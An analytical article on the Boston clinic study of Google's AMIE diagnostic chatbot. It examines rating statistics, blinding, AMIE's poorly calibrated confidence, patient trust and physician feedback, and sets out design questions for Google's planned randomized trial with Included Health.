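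They rated each list and plan on five-point scales. The table shows how many of the 98 median ratings were favourable (the top two points) or unfavourable (the bottom two).

| Scale | AMIE: favourable / unfavourable | PCPs: favourable / unfavourable | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the differential diagnosis | 81 / 4 | 90 / 3 | 0.6 |
| Appropriateness of the plan | 81 / 4 | 92 / 0 | 0.1 |
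| Safety of the plan | 91 / 2 | 93 / 0 | 1.0 |
| Practicality of the plan | 92 / 2 | 98 / 0 | 0.003 |
| Cost effectiveness of the plan | 83 / 4 | 95 / 0 | 0.004 |

The PCPs' plans were significantly better on practicality and cost effectiveness. The gap in practicality was clearest in the number of plans given the highest rating, which was 91 for the PCPs and 73 for AMIE. Most of AMIE's plans still did well on both scales.

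The raters also compared the two plans directly. They preferred the PCP's in 26 cases and AMIE's in 25, and judged them equal in 47. For the lists of diagnoses, they preferred the PCP's in 18 cases and AMIE's in 13, and judged the lists equal in 67.

The rewriting may have made the plans look more alike than they were. Gemini had to write exactly two steps under each heading, each of 10 to 20 words, without adding or removing anything. It could not always keep to this format without changing the content. It would have to fit five tests into two short steps, for example, or write two treatment steps for a plan that recommended no treatment.

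Study staff checked 30 of AMIE's outputs and 30 of the PCPs' for changes that mattered clinically. They flagged one of AMIE's for added information and two for altered information, but none of the PCPs'. The sample is small, but any such error could have raised or lowered AMIE's rating.

The raters judged shortened lists, while the patients and PCPs saw the full ones. Cutting a list could remove the right diagnosis, which was in second place or lower in 33 of AMIE's 88 correct lists. It could also remove far-fetched suggestions that would have counted against AMIE.

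### Similar ratings do not prove equal quality

Brodeur and colleagues conclude that AMIE and the PCPs had similar overall quality. The direct comparison of the plans supports that conclusion for these 98 cases. But in a small study, a real difference can easily fail to reach statistical significance.

The 95% confidence interval for the one-case difference between 26 and 25 runs from about 13 percentage points in AMIE's favour to about 15 in the PCPs' favour, which is too wide to show that the plans were equally good.

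The result for appropriateness is less reassuring than its p-value of 0.1 suggests. Testing five scales made it more likely that one would look significant by chance, so the researchers used the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. If the published values include this correction, as the 1.0 for safety suggests, the uncorrected p-value for appropriateness was about 0.02. That would have counted as significant in a study with only one test.

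The correction is reasonable when researchers want to avoid reporting a difference that does not exist. But it also makes real differences harder to detect, so it does not support a claim that two things are the same. The PCPs' plans received 92 favourable ratings and AMIE's received 81, so a real advantage for the PCPs is quite possible.

Averages also reveal little about the worst plans. Two of AMIE's plans and none of the PCPs' received an unfavourable median rating for safety, which means that at least two of the three raters marked each of those two plans down. The difference could easily be due to chance, but in medicine a rare dangerous plan may matter more than the typical one. Neither of the two plans reached a patient or a PCP.

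### Different information

The PCPs could examine the patient, read the medical record and look at AMIE's notes, while AMIE had only what the patient typed. Brodeur and colleagues think this probably explains why AMIE listed more possible diagnoses and proposed less practical and more expensive plans. That makes sense, because a doctor who has pressed on a patient's abdomen may be able to leave out a scan that AMIE has good reason to suggest.

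The rating criteria also favoured people who knew the hospital, because raters judged how easily a plan could be carried out in "our health system", and most of them worked at Beth Israel Deaconess. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam say the PCPs' experience of the clinic may be one reason for their lead. AMIE had no information about which tests the clinic did on site or how long a referral would take.

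These explanations suggest that AMIE's plans would improve if it had the record and the results of the examination, but the study did not test this. AMIE may also tend to recommend too much, regardless of what information it has, and the researchers say it needs more work on cost and practicality.

The researchers could test this by giving some physicians only the transcripts and asking them to write plans. If their plans were as expensive as AMIE's, the missing information would be the likely cause. In 2024, the researchers used a similar exchange of transcripts to separate AMIE's questioning from its reasoning, but they did not report one in the clinic study.

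The PCPs' plans may also include AMIE's contribution, because the PCPs had access to its notes. If the notes helped them, the study understates how well AMIE did against unaided doctors. If the notes led some PCPs to settle too early on one of AMIE's suggestions, the study understates how well the PCPs would have done without them. The supervisors raised this second possibility in their interviews. The study had no group of PCPs without access to the notes, so readers cannot tell which effect was larger.

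### The raters often guessed correctly

The raters also had to guess which outputs came from AMIE, a check that Szolovits had found lacking in the 2024 exam. Brodeur and colleagues report that the raters made a guess in 84% of cases and guessed correctly in "only 59%" of all cases. They consider the blinding robust and recommend it as a model for clinical trials.

But the disguise was only partly successful. The 59% is a share of all 98 cases, including those in which the raters made no guess. They guessed in about 82 cases (84%) and were right in 58, or roughly 71% of their guesses. Someone tossing a coin would be right about 41 times, and would get 58 or more right less than once in a thousand attempts.

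This does not show that the ratings were biased. A rater may have guessed that a plan was AMIE's because it was impractical. A rater may also have recognised AMIE from its wording or choice of conditions and then marked it more harshly or more generously. The overall figures don't show which happened. The researchers could look at the 40 or so cases in which the raters guessed wrongly or not at all. If the PCPs were also ahead on cost and practicality in those cases, bias would be a less likely explanation.

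### AMIE's confidence was a poor guide

AMIE estimated the probability of each diagnosis on its working list. The researchers stored every version of the list, so they could follow AMIE's reasoning from one message to the next. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract the probabilities and judge whether each version contained the final diagnosis.

They then divided the chats into 55 in which the right diagnosis was first on AMIE's final list and 43 in which it was not. In 33 of those 43, the right diagnosis was lower on the list.

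AMIE's confidence in its leading diagnosis rose as the chat went on, and it spread its probabilities over fewer alternatives. This happened both in the cases it got right and in those it got wrong, and its uncertainty did not differ significantly between the two groups.

AMIE's accuracy, however, stayed about the same throughout the unsuccessful chats. In the successful ones, its list was already much more accurate after the first exchange, and it improved with further questions. Brodeur and colleagues compare the pattern in the unsuccessful chats to premature closure, in which a doctor settles on a diagnosis too early and stops considering others. They also cite studies in which physicians' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

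Premature closure is one possible reason, and missing test results are another. Some of these patients needed a scan or a blood test, and no further question could have supplied the result. With them, AMIE may have asked everything it should have and still not improved. Its mistake would then have been to grow more confident without new evidence to justify it.

The analysis is limited because a language model assigned the probabilities to its own answers, and a model from the same family judged the lists at each step. The groups are also too small to rule out a modest link between confidence and accuracy. Even so, a clinic should not use AMIE's stated confidence to decide which cases a physician can skip. The researchers also doubt that showing doctors AMIE's reasoning would improve their diagnoses, but they did not test this.

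### Why the simulation scores cannot be subtracted

The differences between these figures and AMIE's scores in simulations don't measure the effect of moving to a clinic, and they point in opposite directions. AMIE put the correct diagnosis first in 91% of cases in the 2026 video exam and 56% in the clinic, which is 35 percentage points lower. But its list of ten contained the correct diagnosis in only 59% of the published hospital cases, while its list in the clinic did so in 90%, about 31 points higher.

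The most obvious difference is in the cases. The hospital cases are famous puzzles, while exam organisations write cases that a good doctor can solve in one consultation. Patients at the clinic came with whatever was bothering them, including complaints that went away before anyone found the cause. Their cases were not chosen for having a disease to find, as the original 2024 cases were, so they are more like ordinary primary care.

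The answer key is also different. The diagnosis in an actor's case is correct by definition, whereas the clinic study compared AMIE's diagnoses with medical records, which may be wrong. Errors in the record could lower AMIE's score, and a PCP's reliance on AMIE's list could raise it. In scoring, Tu and colleagues accepted diagnoses that were "closely related" to the right one, whereas the clinic's raters required at least a very close match. Google also changed the base model between the studies and again halfway through the clinic study.

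In 2024, AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than those of PCPs who interviewed the same patient actors and could communicate only by typing. In the clinic, where PCPs worked in their usual way, AMIE no longer had a lead. Brodeur and colleagues describe this as a fairer comparison because each side worked in its most natural form. It is a fairer test of what each can do in its normal conditions. The 2024 exam came closer to testing who reasons better from the same kind of conversation, although having to type put the physicians at a disadvantage.

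The physicians' ability to examine patients and read their records may well explain why AMIE's lead disappeared. But the model, patients, raters and measures also changed, and this time the doctors had AMIE's notes. To isolate the effect of real patients, researchers could write scripts from the clinic's 46 test-confirmed cases, have actors present them to the same version of AMIE, and score the results the same way. Any remaining difference would come mainly from how patients and actors describe their illnesses.

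## What patients and clinicians thought of it

AMIE can help before a visit only if patients are willing to confide in it and doctors find its notes worth reading. Brodeur and colleagues used surveys and interviews to find out what both groups thought.

### Attitudes to AI

The researchers measured patients' opinions of AI with an existing questionnaire, the General Attitudes towards AI Scale. Before the chat, patients rated nine statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Six were favourable, such as "I am impressed by what artificial intelligence can do". The other three expressed worries that hospitals use AI unethically, that it makes many errors and that it is dangerous. The researchers averaged each patient's answers into an overall score and two partial scores, one for perceived usefulness and one for concerns.

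All three scores were more positive after the chat than before it (all p < 0.001). They did not change detectably between then and the survey after the appointment (p = 0.86 for the overall score). The researchers used a Friedman test, which checks whether the same people's scores differ across several occasions, and then compared the surveys in pairs.

Opinions may have changed only slightly despite the small p-values. Brodeur and colleagues chart the scores but do not state the averages in the text. They left out patients who had missed any of the three surveys, so the analysis covered 71 to 88 people. With 80 patients, an average rise of only 0.15 points on the five-point scale could produce a p-value below 0.001 if most patients' scores changed by similar amounts. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam describe the concerns score as staying near neutral, which suggests that patients' worries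 eased only a little.

The two later surveys also contained five extra statements, all favourable to AI. The preprint does not make clear whether these counted towards the averages. If they did, a patient's score could have changed even if their opinion had not. The concerns score, which covered the same three worries each time, also improved, so there was probably some real change.

The cause of the change is harder to identify, because patients filled in the second survey after both the chat and the supervisor's debrief. A few minutes with a reassuring doctor could have improved their opinion of the chatbot. The researchers could have separated the two effects by giving half the patients the survey before the debrief.

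### Ratings of the conversation

The physicians who read the transcripts gave AMIE very high marks overall. Based on the median of three ratings, it received the top mark for addressing the patient's concerns in all 98 cases, for empathy in 92 and for building a relationship in 85. Family history was the weakest area, with the top mark in only 43 cases, although the raters judged that AMIE had not needed to ask about it in another 43. Where nearly every chat got the top mark, the ratings can't distinguish a good chat from an excellent one. The median also hides any disagreement by a single rater.

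Patients rated four of the same qualities: whether AMIE addressed their concerns, checked their understanding, showed empathy and looked after their welfare. Most gave favourable ratings, but they rated AMIE lower than the physicians did on all four. Brodeur and colleagues note that patients and physicians often disagree about ordinary consultations too. They suggest that the physicians may have been impressed because they know how often doctors interrupt patients or miss parts of the history. The patients also had to wait for slow replies, whereas the physicians read a finished transcript.

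On other questions, patients rated AMIE highly for being polite, putting them at ease, listening and explaining their condition. They rated it lower for involving them in treatment decisions and for providing treatment, both of which it was instructed to leave to the PCP. Most said they would be happy to use it again.

Patients were less positive about trusting AMIE. Fewer than half agreed that it would keep their information confidential, and fewer than half agreed that it was honest and trustworthy. Under 10% answered either question unfavourably, so most of those who did not agree were undecided rather than distrustful.

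This result fits poorly with the claim, made in both the preprint and Google's March announcement, that patients' trust in AI increased. That claim is based on the attitude scale, whose nine original statements are about AI in general and do not mention trust. The researchers asked the two direct questions about AMIE only once, after the chat, so nobody knows whether patients trusted it more or less than they had expected to.

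Patients had good reason to be unsure about confidentiality, because a physician read every message, the transcript went to the PCP, and Google would later receive a copy without names. In interviews, patients asked for clearer information about where their data went and what safeguards protected it. A clinic could provide that information, but making the chatbot more polite or empathetic would not be a substitute for it.

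### Why the actors may have been more trusting

Real patients also rated AMIE lower than actors had in the earlier studies, and Brodeur and colleagues name trust as the area where the clinic results were consistently worse. In 2024, the actors had rated AMIE above the physicians for coming across as honest, according to PYMNTS's *Google Claims Healthcare AI More Empathetic, Accurate Than Real-Life Doctors*.

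Brodeur and colleagues think the lower ratings may reflect a basic limit of testing with actors. An actor who types an invented medical history reveals nothing private, so confidentiality hardly matters. An actor also does not have to decide whether to rely on the answer. Real patients have to consider both, so they may rate AMIE lower even if it behaves the same way.

Another possible explanation is that the actors in 2024 did not know whether they were chatting with AMIE or a physician, while every patient in Boston knew it was a chatbot. People may trust the same words less when they know a machine wrote them. The base model, the country and the patients' complaints also differed. Researchers could test the effect of knowing by telling half the actors in a future exam which chats are AMIE's. If those actors trusted it about as little as the Boston patients did, blinding would explain more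 of the difference in trust than acting would.

The physicians' ratings, by contrast, were higher in the clinic than in the 2024 exam, although the exam had used an older model. Brodeur and colleagues take this as a sign that results with actors carry over to real patients. That may be true of how physicians judge a transcript, but an exam with actors may still be a poor guide to how far patients will trust the chatbot.

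### What the PCPs reported

PCPs who had read AMIE's notes found them helpful in preparing for 33 of 44 visits (very helpful for 18 and somewhat helpful for 15). They were neutral about the notes for seven visits and found them somewhat unhelpful for four. Live Well News gives the same total of helpful ratings in its report on the Lancet version.

The resulting 75% excludes the 16 visits with unread notes and the 38 without a survey. The table shows how much the percentage changes depending on which visits are counted.

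| Visits counted | Notes helpful | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PCP confirmed reading the notes | 33 of 44 | 75% |
| PCP returned a survey | 33 of 60 | 55% |
| All visits, if no missing survey would have been favourable | 33 of 98 | 34% |
| All visits, if every missing survey would have been favourable | 71 of 98 | 72% |

The first row is the best estimate of how useful the notes are to a doctor who reads them. The second row is more relevant to a clinic that wants to know how often the whole arrangement helped, and it would apply to all 98 visits if the missing surveys resembled the completed ones. That is uncertain, because PCPs who ignored the notes may also have been less likely to fill in a survey about them.

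The 44 surveys are not 44 independent opinions. Only 11 attending physicians took part, and 62 of the 100 patients had appointments with one of them, so one enthusiastic or sceptical doctor could account for several answers.

PCPs trusted the information from the chat in 28 of the 44 surveys, were neutral in 14 and disagreed in one. In 25 surveys, they thought the chat had definitely or probably changed what they did at the appointment, while in eight they thought it had not. This is a substantial effect if the PCPs were right, but the surveys do not show whether the changes were for the better. For example, a PCP might have asked about a symptom that would otherwise have gone unmentioned, or ordered a test only because AMIE's list had suggested a disease.

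PCPs were asked to explain their survey answers, and the form included three sample reasons why the notes might have been "helpful or unhelpful". All three were favourable, for instance that AMIE had uncovered information the PCP would not otherwise have had. Examples like these can influence what people write, so neutral ones would have been better.

### From gathering facts to checking them

The interviews help explain how the chat might improve a visit. They cannot show how common an experience was, because the researchers grouped the comments into themes without counting how many people had made each one.

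PCPs said the visit had shifted from collecting information to verifying it. With AMIE's notes, they could check the important points of a written history instead of building one up question by question, and spend more of the appointment on advice and treatment. PCPs compared the notes to a third-year medical student's and said they were often more detailed than the clinic's usual intake notes.

PCPs also noticed that patients who had used AMIE arrived with their story and questions in order. Several patients had wanted to use AMIE to prepare this way because they knew the appointment would be short. PCPs contrasted them with patients who search for their symptoms online and bring scattered facts that may not apply to them. Patients who had used AMIE seemed less anxious and seemed to understand their own problem better.

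This second benefit does not depend on the PCP reading the notes, since a patient who has rehearsed the story may explain it better. A clinic might get some of this benefit much more cheaply by asking patients to write down their symptoms and questions beforehand. The study did not compare AMIE with this approach, though patients said they preferred AMIE's detailed questions to the usual checklists.

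Patients described AMIE as empathetic and easy to understand, and some found it less intimidating than a clinician. Many had been sceptical at first. They still doubted that it could manage complex or high-risk problems, and they wanted it used for primary care questions, not emergencies. Of the 20 patients interviewed, 80% were women and 15% were Black, compared with 26% of all participants who were Black, so the interviews may have missed some concerns.

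The supervisors also praised AMIE, and considered it about as capable as a resident when it had clear supervision. But they saw a risk of anchoring, in which PCPs settle too early on AMIE's suggestions. That risk comes from the same change that the PCPs valued. A PCP who begins by checking AMIE's account instead of asking an open question may ask only about what is already in it, and so be less likely to discover a symptom that AMIE left out.

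Supervisors also feared that patients and clinicians might rely on AMIE too much. They were concerned about health anxiety too, which AMIE could worsen by taking every worry seriously or by listing many possible diagnoses in a complicated case. The PCPs' impression that patients were calmer does not rule this out, because a clear explanation may reassure most people and still alarm a few. The researchers did not measure anxiety before and after the chat.

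### Can AMIE improve relations between patients and physicians?

Google made a stronger claim in October 2026, when Schaekermann announced the Lancet version under a headline saying the study suggests that AI "could improve patient-physician relationships". The interviews offer some support for this. PCPs said they built rapport more quickly and could discuss decisions with patients more fully, and patients said the chat made communication easier and increased their trust.

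But these impressions come from people who knew they were trying something new and had no similar visit without AMIE to compare it with. Many patients gave their interviews before they had seen the PCP. It is also hard to judge a relationship that may last for years from one visit, which was not always with the patient's regular doctor. The high marks for "fostering a relationship" concern patients' relationship with AMIE, not the one with their doctor.

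The survey after the appointment addressed the question more directly. It included questions about whether the PCP had seemed well informed, whether patients had avoided unnecessary repetition, and whether the visit had been more efficient than it would have been without AI. The preprint doesn't report the answers. Even very favourable ones would prove little, since many people are satisfied with their doctor anyway.

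The Chinese trial of PreA gives better evidence that a chat beforehand can help, because it had a comparison group. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* reports that patients and the relatives or carers with them rated ease of communication with the specialist at 3.99 out of 5 after using PreA on their own, compared with 3.44 without it. They also found the physician more attentive, although consultations were shorter (3.14 minutes instead of 4.41).

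Information written for patients may also help. *Artificial intelligence-generated pre-visit summaries improved communication outcomes in neurosurgical consultations* (Xi, 2026) describes patients who reported better interactions after receiving plain-language summaries written by AI.

These findings make Google's suggestion plausible, but they come from other systems and from visits to specialists. In the PreA trial, specialists who didn't get the chatbot's report got a sheet with only the patient's age and sex. A Boston primary care physician already has the patient's medical record and much more than three minutes for the visit, so AMIE may have less to add.

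## The next trials and the conditions for routine use

A trial with a comparison group could show whether the chat improves visits, as many patients and PCPs in Boston believed. Google announced one on 3 February 2026, five weeks before it published the Boston results. Schaekermann and Chen wrote that Google would run a nationwide randomized study with Included Health, an American company that provides virtual and in-person care.

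### The study with Included Health

Google and Included Health plan to study the AI in virtual care, in which patients see a clinician remotely. They plan to recruit consenting patients from across the United States and compare the AI's handling of "patient interactions" with standard clinical practice. In February, the study still needed approval from an institutional review board, a committee that decides whether research on people is ethical.

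On 17 June, Schaekermann wrote that Google had "launched a nationwide study" of AI in virtual care. The post does not name Included Health, but the description matches. If it is the same study, the review board had presumably approved it by then. The post gives no enrolment figures or results date. In October, when Schaekermann announced the Lancet paper, Google's evidence from a real clinic was still the Boston study.

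Neither the February post nor the June post gives a registration number, a planned number of participants, a list of outcomes or a clear description of the AI's task. "Patient interactions" could mean an interview before the visit, as in Boston, or a larger part of the visit itself. The American Hospital Association's *Google, Health Systems Collaborate on Evidence-Based AI* (2026) is similarly broad, describing the aim as determining the effect of conversational AI in virtual care.

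Google may have registered the study without mentioning the registration, and some entries appear late. Syfrah (2026) reproduces the entry for another randomized Google study, which began on 21 November 2025 but did not appear in the register until 27 April 2026.

That other study, which is easy to mistake for the one with Included Health, tests Plan for Care Lab, an AI information tool for Fitbit users. According to Clinical Trials Finder, the comparison group gets a "baseline model" of the same tool, so the study apparently compares two versions of the software. Google Research's *SymptomAI* describes a third randomized study, in which 13,917 people each used one of five experimental agents that ask about symptoms. These designs can show which version works best, but not whether any of them improves on a clinic's ordinary care.

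The system in the Included Health study may differ from the version of AMIE that the Boston patients used. Schaekermann and Chen write that it builds on three lines of research: AMIE's work on diagnosis and treatment; the Personal Health Agent, which analyses sleep and activity data from wearable devices and offers coaching; and Wayfinding AI, which helps people find health information through conversation.

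If the new system combines these functions, it could also make new kinds of errors. *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* (Diaz, 2026) reports that a Google health agent, apparently the Personal Health Agent, outperformed Gemini on personal health tasks but had safety gaps in 17% of its summaries. The Boston safety record is weak evidence about a system that does more than AMIE did there. Google would need to specify the trial's system and base model. Preferably, it would also keep both unchanged until the end, which it could not do in Boston.

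### What the Boston researchers want to test

Brodeur and colleagues call for larger comparative studies in a wider range of clinical settings. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam also want to know how the conversation changes with a patient's health literacy, technical skills and experience with chatbots.

Both papers suggest giving AMIE more information. With voice or video, it could take account of a patient's tone and appearance, but Palepu's August announcement of the video version covered only simulated consultations. Brodeur and colleagues expect access to health records to help too. They also mention ambient scribes, programs that listen to a visit and write notes. If a doctor described the physical examination aloud, the scribe could pass the findings to AMIE. AMIE would then have to keep working during the visit, whereas in Boston it had finished before the doctor saw the patient.

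The researchers think AI could eventually make some decisions on its own. Before that, they want studies, with strong safety measures, of patients whom nobody has triaged. This would be a much harder test than the Boston study, where staff had already directed emergencies elsewhere.

The researchers list the exclusion of pregnant patients and mental health complaints as a limitation. A study that included pregnant patients would need an ethics board's approval, while testing AMIE with actors would be an obvious first step for mental health complaints. AMIE would also need to be studied with patients whose primary language is not English, particularly because its accuracy in the 2024 simulations fell most with patients who spoke poor English.

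The table compares these needs with what Google has announced.

| What is needed | Boston clinic study | Included Health study, as announced |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with ordinary care | None | Yes, with random assignment |
| More sites | One primary care practice | Patients nationwide, through one provider |
| Voice or video | Text only | Not stated |
| Access to health records | None | Not stated |
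| Patients without prior triage | None | Not stated |
| Pregnancy and mental health | Excluded | Not stated |
| Evidence on lighter supervision | Physician watched every chat | Not stated |

Even a good result with Included Health might not apply to a clinic like the one in Boston, which saw patients both in person and by telehealth. Like the AI, a doctor on a video call can't press on a patient's abdomen, so the AI would be at less of a disadvantage. The notes might also be more useful to a doctor who has never met the patient than to one who has known the patient for years.

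### What people outside the project ask for

Clinicians and researchers outside the project have also made requests, some of which go further than Google's published plans. To answer the objection about close supervision from Victoria Tzortziou Brown of the Royal College of GPs, researchers would have to test AMIE with only as much supervision as a clinic could provide every day. Google has not said how closely physicians will watch the conversations in the new study.

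The Oxford Internet Institute compares medical chatbots in general to new medicines, which need clinical trials. When it announced a randomized study of chatbots as medical assistants for the public, it called for testing such chatbots with "diverse, real users". The users in the Boston study were real, but 55% reported high health literacy and 46% gave themselves the highest possible scores for technical skills. A nationwide study could include more of the same kind of people unless it deliberately recruits others.

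In *AI in primary care: Secretary, not physician*, Payne, Bean and colleagues (2026) conclude from the same study that chatbots are not yet ready to replace doctors. AMIE's work in Boston falls between those two jobs, because writing up a patient's history resembles a secretary's work but suggesting what might be wrong does not.

A trial could test AMIE's interviews and its suggested diagnoses separately. One group would have an interview and a summary, another would also receive possible diagnoses, and a third would have ordinary care. If the first two groups did equally well, a clinic could leave out the diagnoses and avoid the anxiety and anchoring they may cause. Google has not announced such a design.

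Some outside comments were more enthusiastic. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, told the Science Media Centre that the most advanced systems can match or even surpass doctors in specific tasks, including diagnosis and prescribing. He was commenting on another system and on AMIE's disease management exam, which used actors. Good performance on such tasks is a reason to run a trial, since testing a system that could not do the job would waste patients' time, but it does not predict the trial's result.

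### What to compare the AI with

The comparison group's care determines what a trial can show. "Standard clinical practice" at Included Health may already involve AI, because the company offers its members an AI assistant called Dot. The company says Dot uses members' medical data, insurance claims and benefits to give personal guidance, and that human clinicians remain involved.

If the comparison group can use Dot, the trial will partly compare one AI with another. A small difference between the groups might then mean that both systems help. If the researchers switch Dot off for that group, they will learn more about the effect of Google's system, but the group will no longer reflect the company's standard practice. Either choice is defensible if the researchers report it.

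A trial could also compare the AI with a good form on which patients write down their symptoms and questions. This would be a harder test than comparing it with no preparation.

Supervision can distort the comparison too. In Boston, every patient had a call with a doctor straight after the chat. If only the AI group had such a call, an improvement could come from the extra time with a doctor. Researchers could give the comparison group a similar call, or drop the routine call and have the supervisor speak only to patients who need it.

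Trial designers also have to decide whether to randomize patients or doctors. If the same doctor sees patients from both groups, habits learned from the AI's notes may carry over to the patients seen without them, making the groups look more alike. Randomizing doctors avoids this but requires more patients, because patients of the same doctor tend to get similar care. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of patients per doctor and *r* measures how similar their outcomes are. With 20 patients per doctor and an *r* of 0.05, the trial would have to be almost twice as large.

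### Which outcomes to measure

A correct list of diagnoses may not improve care. Brodeur and colleagues note that earlier diagnostic programs, such as DXplain and Isabel, did about as well as a consensus of experts but had limited impact on patients. The doctor may already have thought of the right diagnosis, or may ignore the program. A trial should therefore measure patient outcomes and how much work the visit takes.

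Missed diagnoses are an obvious outcome to measure, but they are hard to count fairly. Reviewers would have to read the later medical records of both groups without knowing which group had used the AI. If the AI leads doctors to order more tests, they will confirm more diagnoses, including some minor conditions that would have cleared up unnoticed. The AI group would then appear to have better diagnoses even if its patients were no healthier.

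Researchers should also count tests and referrals, especially because raters in Boston judged AMIE's plans less cost-effective than the PCPs'. A trial could show whether the chat leads doctors to order useful tests or unnecessary ones.

Visit time is easier to measure. In the Chinese trial of PreA, consultations were shorter when patients had used the chatbot first. But a clinic saves no time if the consultation is three minutes shorter and the doctor needs four minutes to read the notes. Researchers should include reading and supervision in the total, and separately report how long patients spent typing.

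Harm includes worsening illness after bad advice, delayed treatment, unplanned hospital stays and severe anxiety. These outcomes matter most to patients and are usually the rarest, so measuring them requires the largest trials.

### How many patients a trial needs

For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, such as a correct diagnosis, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

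*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates in the two groups. The factor 7.85 reflects two common standards: an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power) and a 5% chance of finding one if there is none (5% significance).

Suppose doctors make the right diagnosis at 75% of visits and the AI raises this to 80%. The expression in square brackets is 0.1875 + 0.16, or 0.3475. The squared difference between the two rates is 0.0025, so each group needs about 1,100 people. The table gives other examples. The rates are illustrative and do not come from Google's plans.

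| Change to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses rise from 75% to 90% | about 100 |
| Correct diagnoses rise from 75% to 80% | about 1,100 |
| Harm falls from 1% to 0.5% | about 4,700 |
| Harm falls from 0.1% to 0.05% | about 47,000 |

The Boston study had enough patients for only one group in the first row, where the improvement is implausibly large. Completing 100 chats at one practice took from April to November, so a trial of rare harms would need many more clinics or a provider with patients across the country.

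Problems seen in the Boston study could increase the number of participants needed. PCPs confirmed reading AMIE's notes before only 45% of visits. If AMIE raises the rate of correct diagnoses by five percentage points, but only when the doctor reads the notes, and half the doctors read them, the average improvement is 2.5 points. The trial would then need about 4,500 people per group instead of 1,100. Leaving out visits with unread notes would not solve the problem, because doctors who read the notes may also be more careful in other ways.

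Showing that the AI is no more harmful than ordinary care requires a different calculation. Suppose 1% of patients come to harm in ordinary care, and the researchers want to rule out a rate above 1.5% with the AI. If the AI makes no difference, they need about 6,200 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out that higher rate, using a one-sided 2.5% test. A smaller trial that found no significant difference could miss a serious increase in harm.

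Google has not published the size of the Included Health study, so outsiders cannot tell which of these questions it could answer. A trial large enough to detect a change in visit time or patient satisfaction might still be far too small to establish safety.

### How closely physicians should watch

Live supervision protects participants, but it would be expensive in large trials. If each chat and the conversation afterwards took half an hour of a physician's time, supervising 4,700 patients would take 2,350 hours. A clinic that needed this supervision in routine use might save time by having the doctor take the history instead.

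Brodeur and colleagues describe different arrangements used by other companies and researchers. With Mo, a chatbot from Alan Health, a physician must rate every reply within 15 minutes. Therabot's team monitors all its responses and contacts patients if a response is inappropriate or there is an immediate safety concern. Hippocratic AI limits its agents to low-risk tasks that involve no diagnosis, and the agents can hand patients over to nurses. Google's own alternative, which it has tested with actors, withholds individual advice until a physician has reviewed the case.

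Reviewing a chat afterwards costs less than supervising it live, but the review may come too late for someone with chest pain. It also works only if the reviewer catches errors. Brodeur and colleagues warn that patients can't be expected to catch them themselves, and cite research in which people did not always recognise inadequate medical advice. A trial that reduced supervision would therefore need another way to detect emergencies during the chat.

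The researchers hope that studies with continued oversight will show which cases AI could manage with a "human-on-the-loop rather than in-the-loop". A human in the loop takes part in each case, for instance by approving the advice, while a human on the loop monitors the system and steps in when necessary. The researchers do not name any medical complaints that are ready for on-the-loop oversight.

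The researchers could find out by starting with live supervision for everybody and relaxing it for one type of complaint at a time. They would decide beforehand how many chats without a serious error were enough. They would need about 300 just to rule out a serious error rate of 1%. After that, physicians would review chats about that complaint later, but still watch a random sample live. If serious errors were more common in the unwatched chats than in the watched ones, the researchers would restore live supervision.

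In July 2026, Included Health published a paper in *NEJM Catalyst Innovations in Care Delivery* on the clinical governance of a digital assistant that guides patients. Google has not said whether similar rules apply to its joint study with Included Health.

### Release, regulators and products

Google has given no release date for AMIE. Schaekermann and Chen say that conversational medical AI should meet high standards of evidence, similar to those for other medical interventions, but they do not specify what result would be good enough for routine use. They also do not explain in their post what Google would do if the trial found no benefit.

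Brodeur and colleagues say they will work with "research partners, regulators, and healthcare providers" to validate the technology and explore safe uses. They do not name a regulator, mention an application for authorization, or say whether Google would treat AMIE as a medical device under US law. A review board's approval to run a study would not authorize Google to sell the system.

A nationwide study of virtual care must also comply with the laws of each state where its patients are, such as the one that forced the Boston practice to cancel a telehealth appointment. Google has not explained in its announcements who would be responsible if the AI gave harmful advice.

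The researchers have withheld AMIE's code and instructions, but the Gemini models it runs on are generally available through Google Cloud. Other developers can build medical chatbots on the same models without AMIE's design or the Boston study's supervision, and the clinic results would not show that those chatbots were safe.

Google is meanwhile expanding its other health products. *Google Cloud debuts Gemini for healthcare* (Hughes, 2026) reported in November on a platform that automates clinical and administrative tasks. In December, Google released MedGemma 2, an open model that developers can use to build clinical tools, according to *Google deepens clinical AI push with new open model for developers* (Hughes, 2026). Neither launch was a release of AMIE.

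Some related research has already reached consumers. Schaekermann and Chen say the Personal Health Agent informed experiments in Fitbit Labs, including a symptom checker and Plan for Care, which helps people prepare for a doctor's visit.
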